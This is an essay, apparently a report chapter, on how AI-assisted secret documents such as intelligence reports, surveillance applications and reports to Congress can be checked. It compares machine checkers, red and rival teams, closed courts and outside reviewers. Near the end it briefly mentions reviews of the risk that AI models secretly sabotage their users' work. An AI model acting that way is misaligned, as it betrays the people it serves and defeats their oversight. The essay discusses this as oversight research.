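Suppose, with invented rates, that a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct statements. An application with 190 statements and the error rate that the FBI reported would contain between four and five errors. The checker would raise about 13 flags, of which three or four would be real errors. The supervisor would then have to trace 13 statements instead of 190. But about one error per application would remain among the unflagged statements, and a supervisor who takes the absence of a flag as proof would be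 less likely to find it than without the checker.

A bigger problem is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

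Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Kim and colleagues also cite work from the same year by Goel and others, which used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The Pentagon's decision to use several AI vendors may therefore provide less protection than it seems to.

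Suppose a drafting model gets 100 facts wrong, and the checking model, working from its own knowledge, is also wrong about 50 of them. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of those 50 cases, the checker will approve 30 errors. If they matched only by chance, one time in three, it would approve about 17. The checker would disagree with the draft on the remaining errors, which would alert a person even when the checker's own answer was also wrong.

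Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model to mark another's answers. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong on questions they got wrong themselves. This second problem could arise on secret networks if their approved models lag behind the newest ones. An old checker would then flag correct statements in a better model's draft as errors, and staff would learn to ignore it.

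The study has limits as a guide to checking documents. Some wrong answers in a multiple-choice test are more tempting than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance. A few of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. The models are old, although the pattern among the more accurate ones gives little reason to think that newer models fail more independently. Most importantly, the models answered from memory, whereas a document checker can compare the draft with its source. Two models that share many factual errors could still both notice that the manager said "perhaps" in the intercepted phone call where the draft has "will".

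The source file may be more important for a machine checker than for a human one, because without it the machine can only offer a second opinion from a model much like the one that helped write the document. A checker that has the file can be made to quote the passage that supports each statement, and a supervisor can confirm a quotation in a few seconds. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each combination of models against answers known to be correct before relying on one model to grade the other. An agency could run that test on old documents whose errors it has already found. The FBI, for example, has 29 applications that its lawyers have checked line by line.

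## Red teams and rival teams

A source file can't show what a document leaves out. Red teams and rival teams have a better chance of finding omissions. A *red team* is assigned to attack a document's assumptions and conclusions. A *rival team* answers the same question separately, with its own methods and data, and doesn't see the document until it has finished. The two catch different errors, though people often call both "red teaming".

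A red team starts from the finished draft, so it takes fairly little work and is good at finding weak reasoning. But its members tend to argue about what is on the page. If a draft about the imaginary foreign factory leaves out the informant who said it made fertiliser, a red team might attack the chemical weapons theory without learning that he exists. A rival team that searches the files for itself could find his report. The police peer review in Birmingham seems to have accepted the force's account of Amsterdam, so it did the job of neither team.

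AI companies use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave before customers get it. This is worth doing, but it reveals little about any one document. Suppose tests show that a model invents a source in 2% of reports. An agency that uses the model for 5,000 reports should expect about 100 of them to contain an invented source, but the tests can't identify which ones.

### Nuclear weapons without test explosions

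The US nuclear weapons laboratories probably have the most developed secret system of red and rival teams. The evidence from them is about checking methods, not AI. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. A third laboratory, Sandia, handles most other components.

Nuclear weapons designers used to be able to test a device by exploding it underground. The last American test, on 23 September 1992, was the country's 1,030th, according to *Developing the Annual Assessment*, which Wallace (2018) wrote when he was director of Los Alamos. Testing was less conclusive than it sounds. Miller (2025) writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* that the laboratories almost never exploded a weapon in the form the military would use, and never ran enough tests to estimate reliability statistically. Even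 so, a failed test could prove a designer wrong in a way that a colleague's objection can't.

The laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a federal agency, now depend heavily on computer simulations, all of which are imperfect. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains how the laboratories check these simulations. Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and different models of how plutonium behaves under extreme conditions. When they get similar results despite their different assumptions, both have more reason to trust the answer. When they disagree, they look for the cause, and they have settled some long-standing differences about plutonium this way.

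Both laboratories still rely on the same records of old tests and the same inspections of ageing warheads. Miller, a former director of Livermore, notes that there may be several assessments of the weapons but "there is only one set of data". If an instrument gave a false reading in 1985, both laboratories may have fitted their models to it.

### The W76 dual revalidation

In 1996 and 1997 two teams independently assessed the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. One team came from Livermore and Sandia's California branch, and the other came from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in Albuquerque. Each team studied the weapon's design, test history and inspection records in depth to judge whether it still met its military requirements. The teams weren't completely separate, because both Sandia groups drew their component specialists mainly from Albuquerque.

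According to the National Academies, the laboratories learned a good deal from this "dual revalidation" about how to run later reviews. But they did it only once, then switched to smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

The physicist Richard Morse has complained about the treatment of dissent in a joint review of the W76 from the same period, apparently this one. Broad reports in *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* (2005) that Morse joined the assessment in 1996 and argued that the warhead would probably fail. Its uranium case was in places not much thicker than a beer can, and he thought turbulence would stop the main fuel from igniting. Morse said he was soon "disinvited" from the evaluation. He and other critics put their case to officials at a secret meeting in March 2004, which he described as "a verbal mud-wrestling match".

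Everet Beckner, who oversaw the arsenal, told Broad that the joint review had found the W76 to be "a pretty good weapon" and that the 2004 meeting had left him highly confident in it. Officials also pointed to past test explosions of the warhead. Morse may well have been wrong, but if he was excluded from the review for his views, its favourable conclusion is worth less. Outsiders could do little except consider people's motives, which could not settle whether the warhead's case would hold. Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, noted that the alleged flaw would be a perfect excuse for anyone who wanted to resume testing or design new warheads. The laboratories had an interest in defending a weapon they had already certified.

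### Red teams by law, rival teams by choice

A December 2002 law made red teams a compulsory part of the laboratories' annual assessment of the nuclear stockpile. Under the U.S. Code, each laboratory's head must use a red team that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team challenges the assessment and reports its findings to the laboratory's head.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, describes red teams whose members could interview employees without warning management. Some members were retired, and people at the laboratories thought this made them more independent. The teams were expected to question the people responsible for the assessment and make recommendations, but they had no budget of their own and couldn't run experiments or gather data.

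Rival teams returned in 2008, when the laboratories' directors and the NNSA created the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, or INWAP. A team from Livermore assesses each Los Alamos weapon, and Los Alamos does the same for Livermore's. The visiting team builds its own simulation of the weapon and reports directly to the director of the laboratory responsible for it. Congress later authorised teams of this kind and specified that they should have access to all the test data, make independent calculations and pursue their own experiments. Under the law, the NNSA "may" establish these teams but must use red teams, which are cheaper and less thorough.

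*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) sets out the yearly timetable at Los Alamos. Four Livermore teams, one each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads, give the technical staff preliminary reports in April. The teams brief the director in August, and he signs his letter on the state of the weapons by the end of September. The teams' written reports don't arrive until December, so the director has to rely on the briefings and earlier drafts.

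The law requires a director's report to summarise the findings of the red team and any rival team. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass the report to the President unchanged, and the President then forwards it to Congress. This gives the reviewers much stronger protection than an analyst has when her boss dislikes her objection, although the director writes the summary himself. The submissions to the President and Congress are classified, so the public can't compare the summary with what the reviewers found.

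### How well the laboratories' reviews work

The National Academies estimated that each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews related to nuclear weapons a year. Roughly half are entirely internal, and the rest include people from another laboratory or from outside the weapons complex. The committee judged the system healthy overall, but warned that a review group of only insiders may be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses.

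In one of its examples, Sandia's staff missed a mathematical error in the design of a safety signal for arming a weapon, despite in-house reviews. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both laboratories adopted it. Both people brought unexpected expertise, as Chris Rudge did to Deloitte's footnotes, but the laboratories had to find them and give them access.

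The committee looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and found no clear ones. This is limited evidence that review works, because nobody has exploded one of these weapons since 1992, and a mistake that every reviewer missed could stay hidden for decades. The committee also found few cases in which review had led to a major change of course. It thought this was partly because the designers were usually right, and partly because they caught their own mistakes while recalculating everything for the reviewers. It thought this preparation might be the most important benefit of review.

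A designer who has to defend a calculation in front of a rival will go over it again, so secret reviewers may replace some of the deterrent effect of a public audience. AI could remove this benefit, because an analyst who asks a chatbot to prepare answers for the red team may learn nothing about the draft's mistakes.

Finding an error didn't always get it fixed. The committee heard that the Air Force or Navy had sometimes declined to act on reviewers' recommendations, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. In another case, the review's results weren't solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a proper repair.

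The setting of a review also affects how people take criticism. In the design competition for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a programme Congress later cancelled, the two laboratories criticised each other's designs at a large meeting that included military and NNSA officials. Both designs improved, but the meeting left resentment that the committee could still detect in 2015. INWAP teams report only to the director who requested the review, and no funding depends on the result. This makes frank criticism easier, but fewer people hear it.

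The two laboratories could gradually lose the differences that make them useful to each other. Staff and managers move between them, and the government encourages them to share codes and methods. The National Academies reported that some observers feared this would compromise the laboratories' independence. The committee told the directors to watch who sat on review panels, and recommended that the laboratories keep using different methods despite the higher cost.

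Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that the two laboratories again conducted a formal, comprehensive review of each other's weapons as part of the latest annual assessment. It also describes a new classified computing hub for the whole weapons complex, with Livermore as the main data centre. Laboratories can share computers without sharing codes, but a common platform will make sharing codes more tempting.

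Miller wrote his 2025 assessment in reply to Mark Schneider, who wants the United States to resume nuclear testing and argues that "vested interests have developed at the labs". Miller says that in his experience the reviews were intense and the reviewers were true peers who had done independent work. He spent his career at Livermore, so he may be inclined to defend the laboratories, which makes his criticisms of them more persuasive. He considers overconfidence their main risk and recommends a compulsory external review with access to all the classified data. He says the last comparable review was in 1999.

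### Team B, the Red Cell and Israel's devil's advocates

Intelligence agencies have a harder job than the laboratories, where two physicists can compare the explosive yields they calculate for a warhead. Intelligence analysts may disagree about what a foreign government wants, with no calculation to settle it.

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts write their own assessments of Soviet military power using the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which covered Soviet strategic aims. It concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

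Team B had its own methods and people, but officials had chosen members who already took a grim view of the Soviet Union. A Senate committee later criticised the panel for representing only one segment of expert opinion. The panel also treated missing evidence as a warning sign. When it found no proof that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines without sound, it suggested that such a system might already be in use. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly double the actual number.

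Pipes continued to defend the panel, particularly its claim that Soviet planners thought seriously about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Its weapons forecasts look much worse. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency had repeatedly overestimated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise, so Team B was wrong to argue for higher estimates. A rival team chosen for its conclusions has its own bias, even if that bias differs from the original team's.

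The CIA set up its Red Cell just after the attacks of September 2001. Its analysts usually write short, deliberately provocative papers about what would follow if a common assumption were wrong, rather than redoing an existing analysis. One paper, leaked in 2010, was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. This approach can expose a shared assumption, but it is unlikely to catch a misquoted intercept in someone else's report. So little of the Red Cell's work is public that outsiders can't tell how often it has changed an assessment.

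Israeli military intelligence created a devil's-advocate unit after its analysts failed to predict the surprise attack of October 1973. The unit's officers argue against the prevailing view and can take their papers directly to senior decision-makers. Before Hamas attacked in October 2023, the prevailing view was that it didn't want a major war. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the unit warned more than once in the weeks before the attack that this view could be wrong, but the warnings didn't change the general assessment.

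The unit may have been easy to discount because disagreeing was its job, but other people's warnings failed too. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit noticed that a Hamas exercise resembled an attack plan Israel had already obtained. She believed what she was saying and had specific evidence, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The last of the five premises, that someone acts when a reviewer reports an error, failed most clearly.

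### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments published in 2001 by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues suggest that people respond differently to a critic who is playing a part. Small groups discussed a problem while one person disagreed with the majority. In some groups the dissenter seemed sincere, and in others everyone knew that the researchers had assigned her to play devil's advocate. The groups with a seemingly sincere dissenter produced more and better ideas, even compared with groups that knew the devil's advocate believed the position she argued. In related work, Nemeth's team found that devil's advocates could prompt people to think of more support for their original view.

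These were short laboratory exercises, and the researchers counted thoughts and solutions, not errors found in real documents. Assigned dissent is probably worse than genuine dissent but better than none. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply accepting an expert's recommendation.

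An agency can't order people to disagree sincerely, but it can look for staff who already doubt a draft and put them on the red team. It can also ask a rival team for an answer without telling it which answer would count as dissent, so that any disagreement is sincere.

Asking a chatbot to "argue against this assessment" is the easiest form of assigned dissent. The model will object to almost any assessment, including a correct one, so an objection alone is little reason to doubt the assessment. The objections could still be useful if each one points to evidence that a person can look up.

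### A rival team for an AI-assisted report

A rival team has to be independent of both the analyst and the AI model the analyst used. It should use a different model, preferably from another company, though even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. For the most important reports, it would be safer still for the rival team to work without AI.

A rival team also needs to do its own searching, or it will miss whatever the first model's search missed. It shouldn't see the draft, or even the draft's conclusion, until it has filed its own answer. People who know that the weapons desk has found a chemical plant will tend to look for chemicals. For the same reason, "What does this factory make?" is a better question than "Is this factory making nerve gas?"

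Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search has a 30% chance of missing an important report. Two fully independent searches would both miss it only 9% of the time. But if half of a single search's misses happen because someone filed the report under the wrong name, where no search will find it, two teams would both miss it about 18% of the time. The rival team still removes a good part of the risk, but adding more teams could never reduce it below 15%.

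Suppose an AI-assisted draft about the factory contains four errors. The red team also checks the evidence the draft cites. After the rival team finishes, a third person compares its report with the draft and goes back to the evidence wherever the two differ.

| Error in the draft | Red team | Rival team and comparison |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out the informant who said the plant makes fertiliser | Probably misses it | Finds it if the new search turns up his report |
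| It changes the manager's "perhaps" to "will" | Finds it by checking the call | Finds it if the rival team also uses the call |
| It invents a visit by the defence minister | Finds it by asking for the source | Finds it only if someone asks why just one report mentions the visit |
| It counts storage tanks that belong to the plant next door, because the archive mislabelled the photograph | Misses it | Misses it, because both teams used the same label |

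The invented visit is easy to overlook. Two good reports on the same subject will differ in dozens of harmless details, so the person comparing them may assume that the rival team just left the visit out. Even with a rival team, a report still needs a source file, and someone still has to trace each factual claim to its source.

The mislabelled photograph is a more basic problem, because a different AI model won't help if the evidence itself is wrong. Two teams can also both believe a lying informant or rely on the same bad translation. The only remedy is evidence from another source, such as a new photograph or an ally's own informant.

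Rival teams take a lot of staff time. If a report takes three working days, a second version takes about three more, and comparing them might take another day. For an agency that writes 1,000 such reports a year, doing this every time would add 4,000 working days to the original 3,000. Doing it for the 50 reports most likely to lead to an arrest or a military operation would add 200 days, or about 7%. AI could cut the time needed for the second draft to almost nothing, but it would save much less on the comparison.

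Urgent reports may not leave time for a rival team. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship couldn't have waited four days for another assessment, but they could have asked someone who hadn't seen the AI-assisted report to read the ship's manifest and say what was on board.

When two teams agree, decision-makers will be more confident, perhaps too confident if both teams relied on the same photograph. The final report should therefore list the evidence that both answers depend on, so readers know which single mistake could make both teams wrong.

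## Review behind closed doors by judges, lawyers and legislators

Red teams and rival teams usually report to the organisation whose document they are testing. In a *sealed review*, outsiders with permission to see the secret material examine the document in private. Judges do this when they read a wiretap application, and members of Congress do it when they read a classified report. They can see evidence that Chris Rudge couldn't, and they don't work for the author's boss. But they aren't allowed to tell anyone else what they have read, so they usually have to persuade someone in the room to fix any error they find, and nobody else is likely to catch an error they miss.

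### A judge who hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court normally receives a proposed application at least a week before the government wants a decision. The judge hears only from the government but can ask questions, and the government may withdraw the application or revise it before filing a final version.

The US Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the court received 257 proposed applications for wiretaps and searches in 2025. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, refused part of 15 and refused three outright. It changed or refused 39% of them, up from about 26% in 2024. Counting only final applications makes the court look much more compliant, because most of the changes happen earlier. It modified eight of the 250 final applications for electronic surveillance and approved at least some surveillance in all of them.

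These figures are a poor measure of factual errors. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts explains that a modification is a change to the order, such as a shorter period of surveillance or a different description of the target. Facts that the government adds or corrects in response to a judge's questions don't count as modifications. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many wrong statements the judges catch. The judges do miss some, since the court had approved all 29 of the applications in which auditors and FBI lawyers later looked for errors.

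The court can also appoint outside advisers, known as *amici curiae* (friends of the court), and normally has to when an application raises a new or significant question of law. Since April 2024 it has also had to appoint one when it reviews the rules for collecting foreigners' communications without individual warrants. In 2024 the surveillance court and its appeals court made seven appointments, involving five people, while the surveillance court received 352 applications. Even if each appointment had concerned a different application, the advisers would have seen only 2% of them.

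Their main job is to argue about law, so they would be well placed to spot an invented precedent but not a misquoted phone call. Goitein, who ran the Brennan Center's national security programme, suggested a broader role in *Top Experts Analyze Inspector General's Report Finding Problems in FBI Surveillance Process* (Goitein, McCabe and colleagues, 2020). She wanted the judges to check the FBI's source files themselves, or appoint advisers to do it, at least when the target was American, though she accepted that this would slow the process considerably.

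Mary McCord, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, made a less demanding suggestion in the same collection. She recalled that prosecutors became more careful about disclosing evidence helpful to defendants after judges began asking many more questions about it and penalising lapses. The surveillance court could similarly ask whether AI helped write an application and who checked the text against the evidence. An agent who expects those questions has a reason to make sure the text is checked, even if the judge never sees the file.

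### Britain's special advocates

In some British civil cases, the court can use a *closed material procedure* to rely on evidence that one side never sees. Typically someone is suing the government, and the claimant and their lawyers have to leave while the court hears the secret evidence. A *special advocate*, a barrister with a security clearance, stays to represent the claimant's interests.

Before Parliament extended this procedure to ordinary civil claims in 2013, the government could protect secret evidence only by keeping it out of the case. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022) sets out the government's argument that it therefore had to settle some claims it might have won. Sir Duncan Ouseley, the retired judge who wrote the report, concluded that the procedure was meeting its aims and that most of the fears about it had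 not come true. He also made 20 recommendations for improving it.

The procedure is rare. In the year to June 2025, courts received 13 applications to use it under the 2013 law and allowed its use 16 times, some of them in response to earlier applications, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026). They gave five secret and six public final judgments on the substance of cases, and didn't revoke permission in any case. These figures leave out immigration appeals and some other proceedings, which have their own closed hearings. Nobody seems to have counted how often a special advocate changed the result.

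In *Al-Libi v Home Office*, the High Court judge Chamberlain (2026) notes that special advocates have used what they learned in one secret case to discover that the government had withheld material in another. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, alleges that British intelligence agencies were complicit in his torture by the CIA. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had worked on another prisoner's very similar claim. She used her files from that case to argue that the government should search more widely for relevant documents in al-Libi's, and in December 2025 Chamberlain ruled in her favour.

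The following month, lawyers at the Secret Intelligence Service pressed for the return of those files. On 20 January 2026, government staff went to her chambers while she was out, took the files and her notes from her safe, and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. One of the staff was on the legal team for the other side of the case. Intelligence agency lawyers had discussed reporting her to her vetting officer and her professional regulator.

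Chamberlain found that there had never been any basis for suggesting she acted improperly. He also found that the entry was lawful, that the intelligence officers had genuine security reasons for wanting the files back, and that no lawyer for the government had read them. She got the files back in February, and the head of the government's legal service apologised for "a collective failure". Even so, a reviewer who has to keep her notes where her opponents can remove them is less independent than she appears. Chamberlain also held that advocates need permission from the court or the government before using secret documents from one case in another, which will make it a little harder to notice when an agency tells two courts different things.

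### What the advocates complain about

A special advocate can talk freely to the client only before seeing the secret evidence, and any contact after that needs permission. *Closed material procedures in English family law* (2017) quotes the senior judge Lord Bingham, who explained that this matters because in an ordinary case the client tells the lawyer where the other side's witnesses are weak.

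Suppose an intelligence report places the client at a meeting in Leeds on 3 May, when he was in hospital. He could easily disprove it, but his advocate can't simply ask where he was that day, because the question would reveal something about the report. Under an informal arrangement dating from 2016, she can send her proposed question to the government's lawyers, and if they agree, she doesn't need to ask the court. But this shows her opponents what she wants to know. In *Closed material procedure* (2024), the UK government agreed to put this arrangement into the formal rules, along with a confidential channel for some other messages.

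Late evidence makes the problem worse. Ouseley recommended that advocates in Northern Ireland receive secret witness statements well before a hearing, so that they could press for more disclosure and, if they got it, take instructions. The government refused, saying that courts there don't generally require an exchange of witness statements in such claims. It did promise a searchable database of secret judgments. Without one, lawyers on both sides have had to rely largely on colleagues' memories to find relevant earlier rulings.

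The advocates can find it hard even to complain. In 2021, 33 of them wrote a joint submission to Ouseley's review. They waited 16 days for clearance to publish it, which came less than a week before the deadline for evidence, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). Some officials had also objected to their discussing the procedure in public. One of the 33, Angus McCullough, later called the government's response to the review a profound disappointment, and wrote in *Washed-up* (2024) that he would not return to the role until the government carried out the reforms.

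### A false statement that everyone in the room believed

The procedure failed in a case about an MI5 informant known as X. The case did not involve AI, but it shows how a false statement can survive several sealed reviews. In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying X. An MI5 officer, Witness A, gave evidence that the agency had followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying that X worked for it. The BBC's special advocates questioned this, and the witness replied with more detail.

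The evidence was false, because another MI5 officer had told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone in 2020 that X was an informant. The court learned of this only because De Simone later found his notes and recordings of the conversations, according to the High Court's *Attorney General v BBC and Beth v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025). By then MI5 had relied on the same evidence in two other sets of proceedings. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Beth v Security Service* (2025) repeats the High Court's finding that the advocates, both courts and the official who oversees the agencies' powers all appeared to have been misled. It adds that each of these safeguards depends on the agencies' candour.

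Four sets of reviewers gave much less protection than one might expect because they all relied on MI5 for the facts, whereas De Simone had his own record. An intelligence agency that unknowingly repeated an AI fabrication could mislead a court in the same way, and its witness might be more convincing because he believed what he was saying.

### An AI-assisted filing in a closed court

Suppose the government files a secret application that AI helped to write. The application cites a court decision that doesn't exist, changes an informant's "might" to "will", and leaves out a hospital record showing that the target was elsewhere.

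A judge hearing only one side has no opposing lawyer to check the citations, but she could discover that the fake decision doesn't exist by looking it up. To find the changed word, she would have to ask for the informant's original report, and nothing in the application would show that she needed to. She probably wouldn't learn of the hospital record at all.

A special advocate would do better on the first two errors, provided the government had disclosed the informant's report. Her job is to challenge the government's case, so she has a reason to compare its claims with the evidence. But she can't easily ask the client about the hospital, and he is the person most likely to know about it. If the record isn't in the secret files either, she won't find it however carefully she reads them.

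A court could improve its chances of catching errors while keeping the proceedings closed. It could require the government to hand over a source file, with copies of the cases it cites, and to say where AI was used. It could also appoint an adviser to search the underlying files for evidence in the target's favour, which is the only one of these steps likely to turn up an omission.

### An arbitration nobody else could read

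In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to have a private decision-maker settle it, usually confidentially. The public doesn't see the award, but the losing party does, and has the same motive to find errors as an opponent in court. *LaPaglia v. Valve* tested whether the losing party's scrutiny is a sufficient check.

LaPaglia, who used the online games shop Steam, accused the American company that runs it, Valve, of anticompetitive practices. According to Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator ruled for Valve in a 29-page award, which he issued 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas and New Year holidays. In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, alleging in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (2025) that the arbitrator had relied on AI to decide the case.

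Part of his evidence was weak. His lawyer's clerk had shown ChatGPT a paragraph and asked who wrote it, and the chatbot answered that the awkward, repetitive phrasing suggested AI. People also write that way, and a chatbot's guess about authorship proves very little. The better evidence, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, was that the award stated uncited facts about the games market that neither side had put in evidence or argued. An arbitrator could have added these from his own general knowledge, but they didn't belong in the award whether he or an AI supplied them. Only someone who knew the private record of the case could have noticed that they came from outside it.

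In December 2025 the court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 minimum for the other route into federal court, as Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains. The court therefore did not decide whether the arbitrator had used AI, or whether that would have been a reason to cancel the award.

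LaPaglia found what he believed were errors, but he couldn't get a court to rule on them. The allegations became public only because he lost and sued. If he had won, he would have had no reason to complain about the same passages, and Valve might have kept quiet to avoid publicity. Because arbitration is confidential, nobody knows how often arbitrators use AI.

### Congressional committees

The intelligence committees in Congress read classified reports and question officials in closed hearings. They have the small staffs and limited access that Deeks describes, and they also struggle to find time to read. In October 2002, before Congress voted to authorise war with Iraq, its members could read a classified estimate of about 90 pages on Iraq's weapons. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary.

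When a committee has the time, it can check an agency thoroughly. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent several years reviewing more than six million pages of records on the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. In 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. It concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress and the White House inaccurate information about how well its harsh interrogations worked. The CIA disputed many of the conclusions. The full study, of more than 6,000 pages, is still classified.

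The staff could find contradictions because they had the original cables and emails to compare with what officials had told Congress. But CIA employees searched the computers the staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised. This episode and the removal of Toney's notes both show how awkward it is to investigate an agency on equipment it controls.

### When the overseer's reading is AI-written

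Committees rarely have six million pages of raw records. They mostly rely on reports that agencies write for them, some now with the help of AI. On 12 June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, how he prepares an annual report to Congress. He said he loads the papers into an AI tool and in five hours gets a draft that would "otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

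Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* describes a second example. In April, Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, said he had told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report that Congress required, and that a week later the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman didn't name the report, so outsiders can't judge its quality for themselves.

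Neither official appears to have described how anyone checked the text, and Ars Technica found it unclear what review the Pentagon has in place. Michael's five hours may not include checking, and if they do, they are unlikely to be enough for a long report. Reading 1,000 pages of source papers at two minutes a page would take 33 hours.

It is also unclear whether either report was secret. A report written on GenAI.mil shouldn't contain classified information, but it may contain controlled information that the Pentagon sends only to the committees. Congress also often allows a classified annex. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from about 500 in 2000. There seems to be no public list of which reports AI helped to write, let alone which of those are closed to outside readers.

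Congress could benefit if AI speeds up drafting. The Pentagon has long struggled to deliver its reports to Congress on time, and a late report may arrive after the budget decision it was meant to inform. But someone who has spent 200 hours writing a report knows the subject well enough to answer questions at a hearing, while an official who has spent five hours supervising an AI draft may know only what is in it. If the draft leaves out a failed weapons test, the official may not know about the test and so couldn't tell the committee about it when questioned.

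If congressional committee staff ask a chatbot to summarise a misleading report, even an accurate summary will usually mislead them. They would do better to pick a few statements from each report at random and ask for the evidence behind them. Unlike most other readers, Congress writes the laws that require the reports, so it could require each one to disclose how AI was used and to come with a source file that cleared staff can open.

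### Outside reviewers of AI companies' safety reports

AI companies publish reports on the dangers of their own models but remove some passages to protect trade secrets or security. Readers of the public version can't tell whether the missing text supports the conclusions or undermines them. Anthropic has tried to address this by giving unredacted reports to METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR then publishes its opinion of the report and, unusually for a sealed review, of the redactions.

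The first of these reviews covered the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model might secretly work against the people who use it. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions, asked for further evidence that wasn't public, and concluded that the redactions were "justified on balance". Both the report and the review went through several revisions, and Anthropic said that METR's questions had raised new points and sped up some changes in Anthropic's practices. METR (2026) reviewed a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, in the same way.

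Another review, in May 2026, covered Anthropic's case about the risk of catastrophe if its models automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They also tried to mark where private evidence had influenced their conclusions, which helps readers see how much they are taking on trust. Such reviews now seem routine, as METR published two more in October and November, both on Anthropic's August 2026 report.

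If METR is honest and competent, its approval shows that someone outside Anthropic has read the redacted passages and doesn't think removing them makes the public version misleading. It doesn't show that the unredacted report is correct or complete. METR assesses the company's argument, largely using evidence the company supplies. If Anthropic's staff had overlooked a failed test, the unredacted report would omit it too, and METR would learn of it only by asking the right question.

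How much readers can trust an approval also depends on how likely the reviewer is to publish a bad verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company report in five hides something damaging behind its redactions, and that a reviewer approves 95% of the honest reports. If the reviewer also approves 10% of the misleading ones, about 3% of approved reports are misleading. If the reviewer fears losing access and approves 60% of the misleading ones, the figure rises to about 14%, but readers see the same statement of approval.

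METR acknowledged this weakness in a different project, a pilot for which several AI companies gave it private information. Each company could withdraw without a public announcement, and could have METR remove or anonymise its information. METR mentioned removals only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* therefore warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". When companies can withdraw quietly, those with the most to hide may be missing from the published results.

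A reviewer can reduce the need for trust by describing what was removed. After METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 with some passages missing, Sato, a METR staff member, listed them in an online discussion. They included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions. Readers still had to trust him on that, but they knew what kind of evidence they were missing. A congressional committee could publish a similar list for a redacted intelligence assessment and say whether any hidden passages contradict the public ones.

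## Inspectors general

An inspector general has a legal right to get the evidence, whereas METR sees only what Anthropic hands over, and a judge who reads a secret wiretap application depends on the government for the facts. Most American inspectors general oversee a single department or agency from inside it. They can demand its records, question its staff, and start many reviews without asking the agency's head. They must report their findings to Congress, and they run hotlines for employees who want to report wrongdoing without going through their boss.

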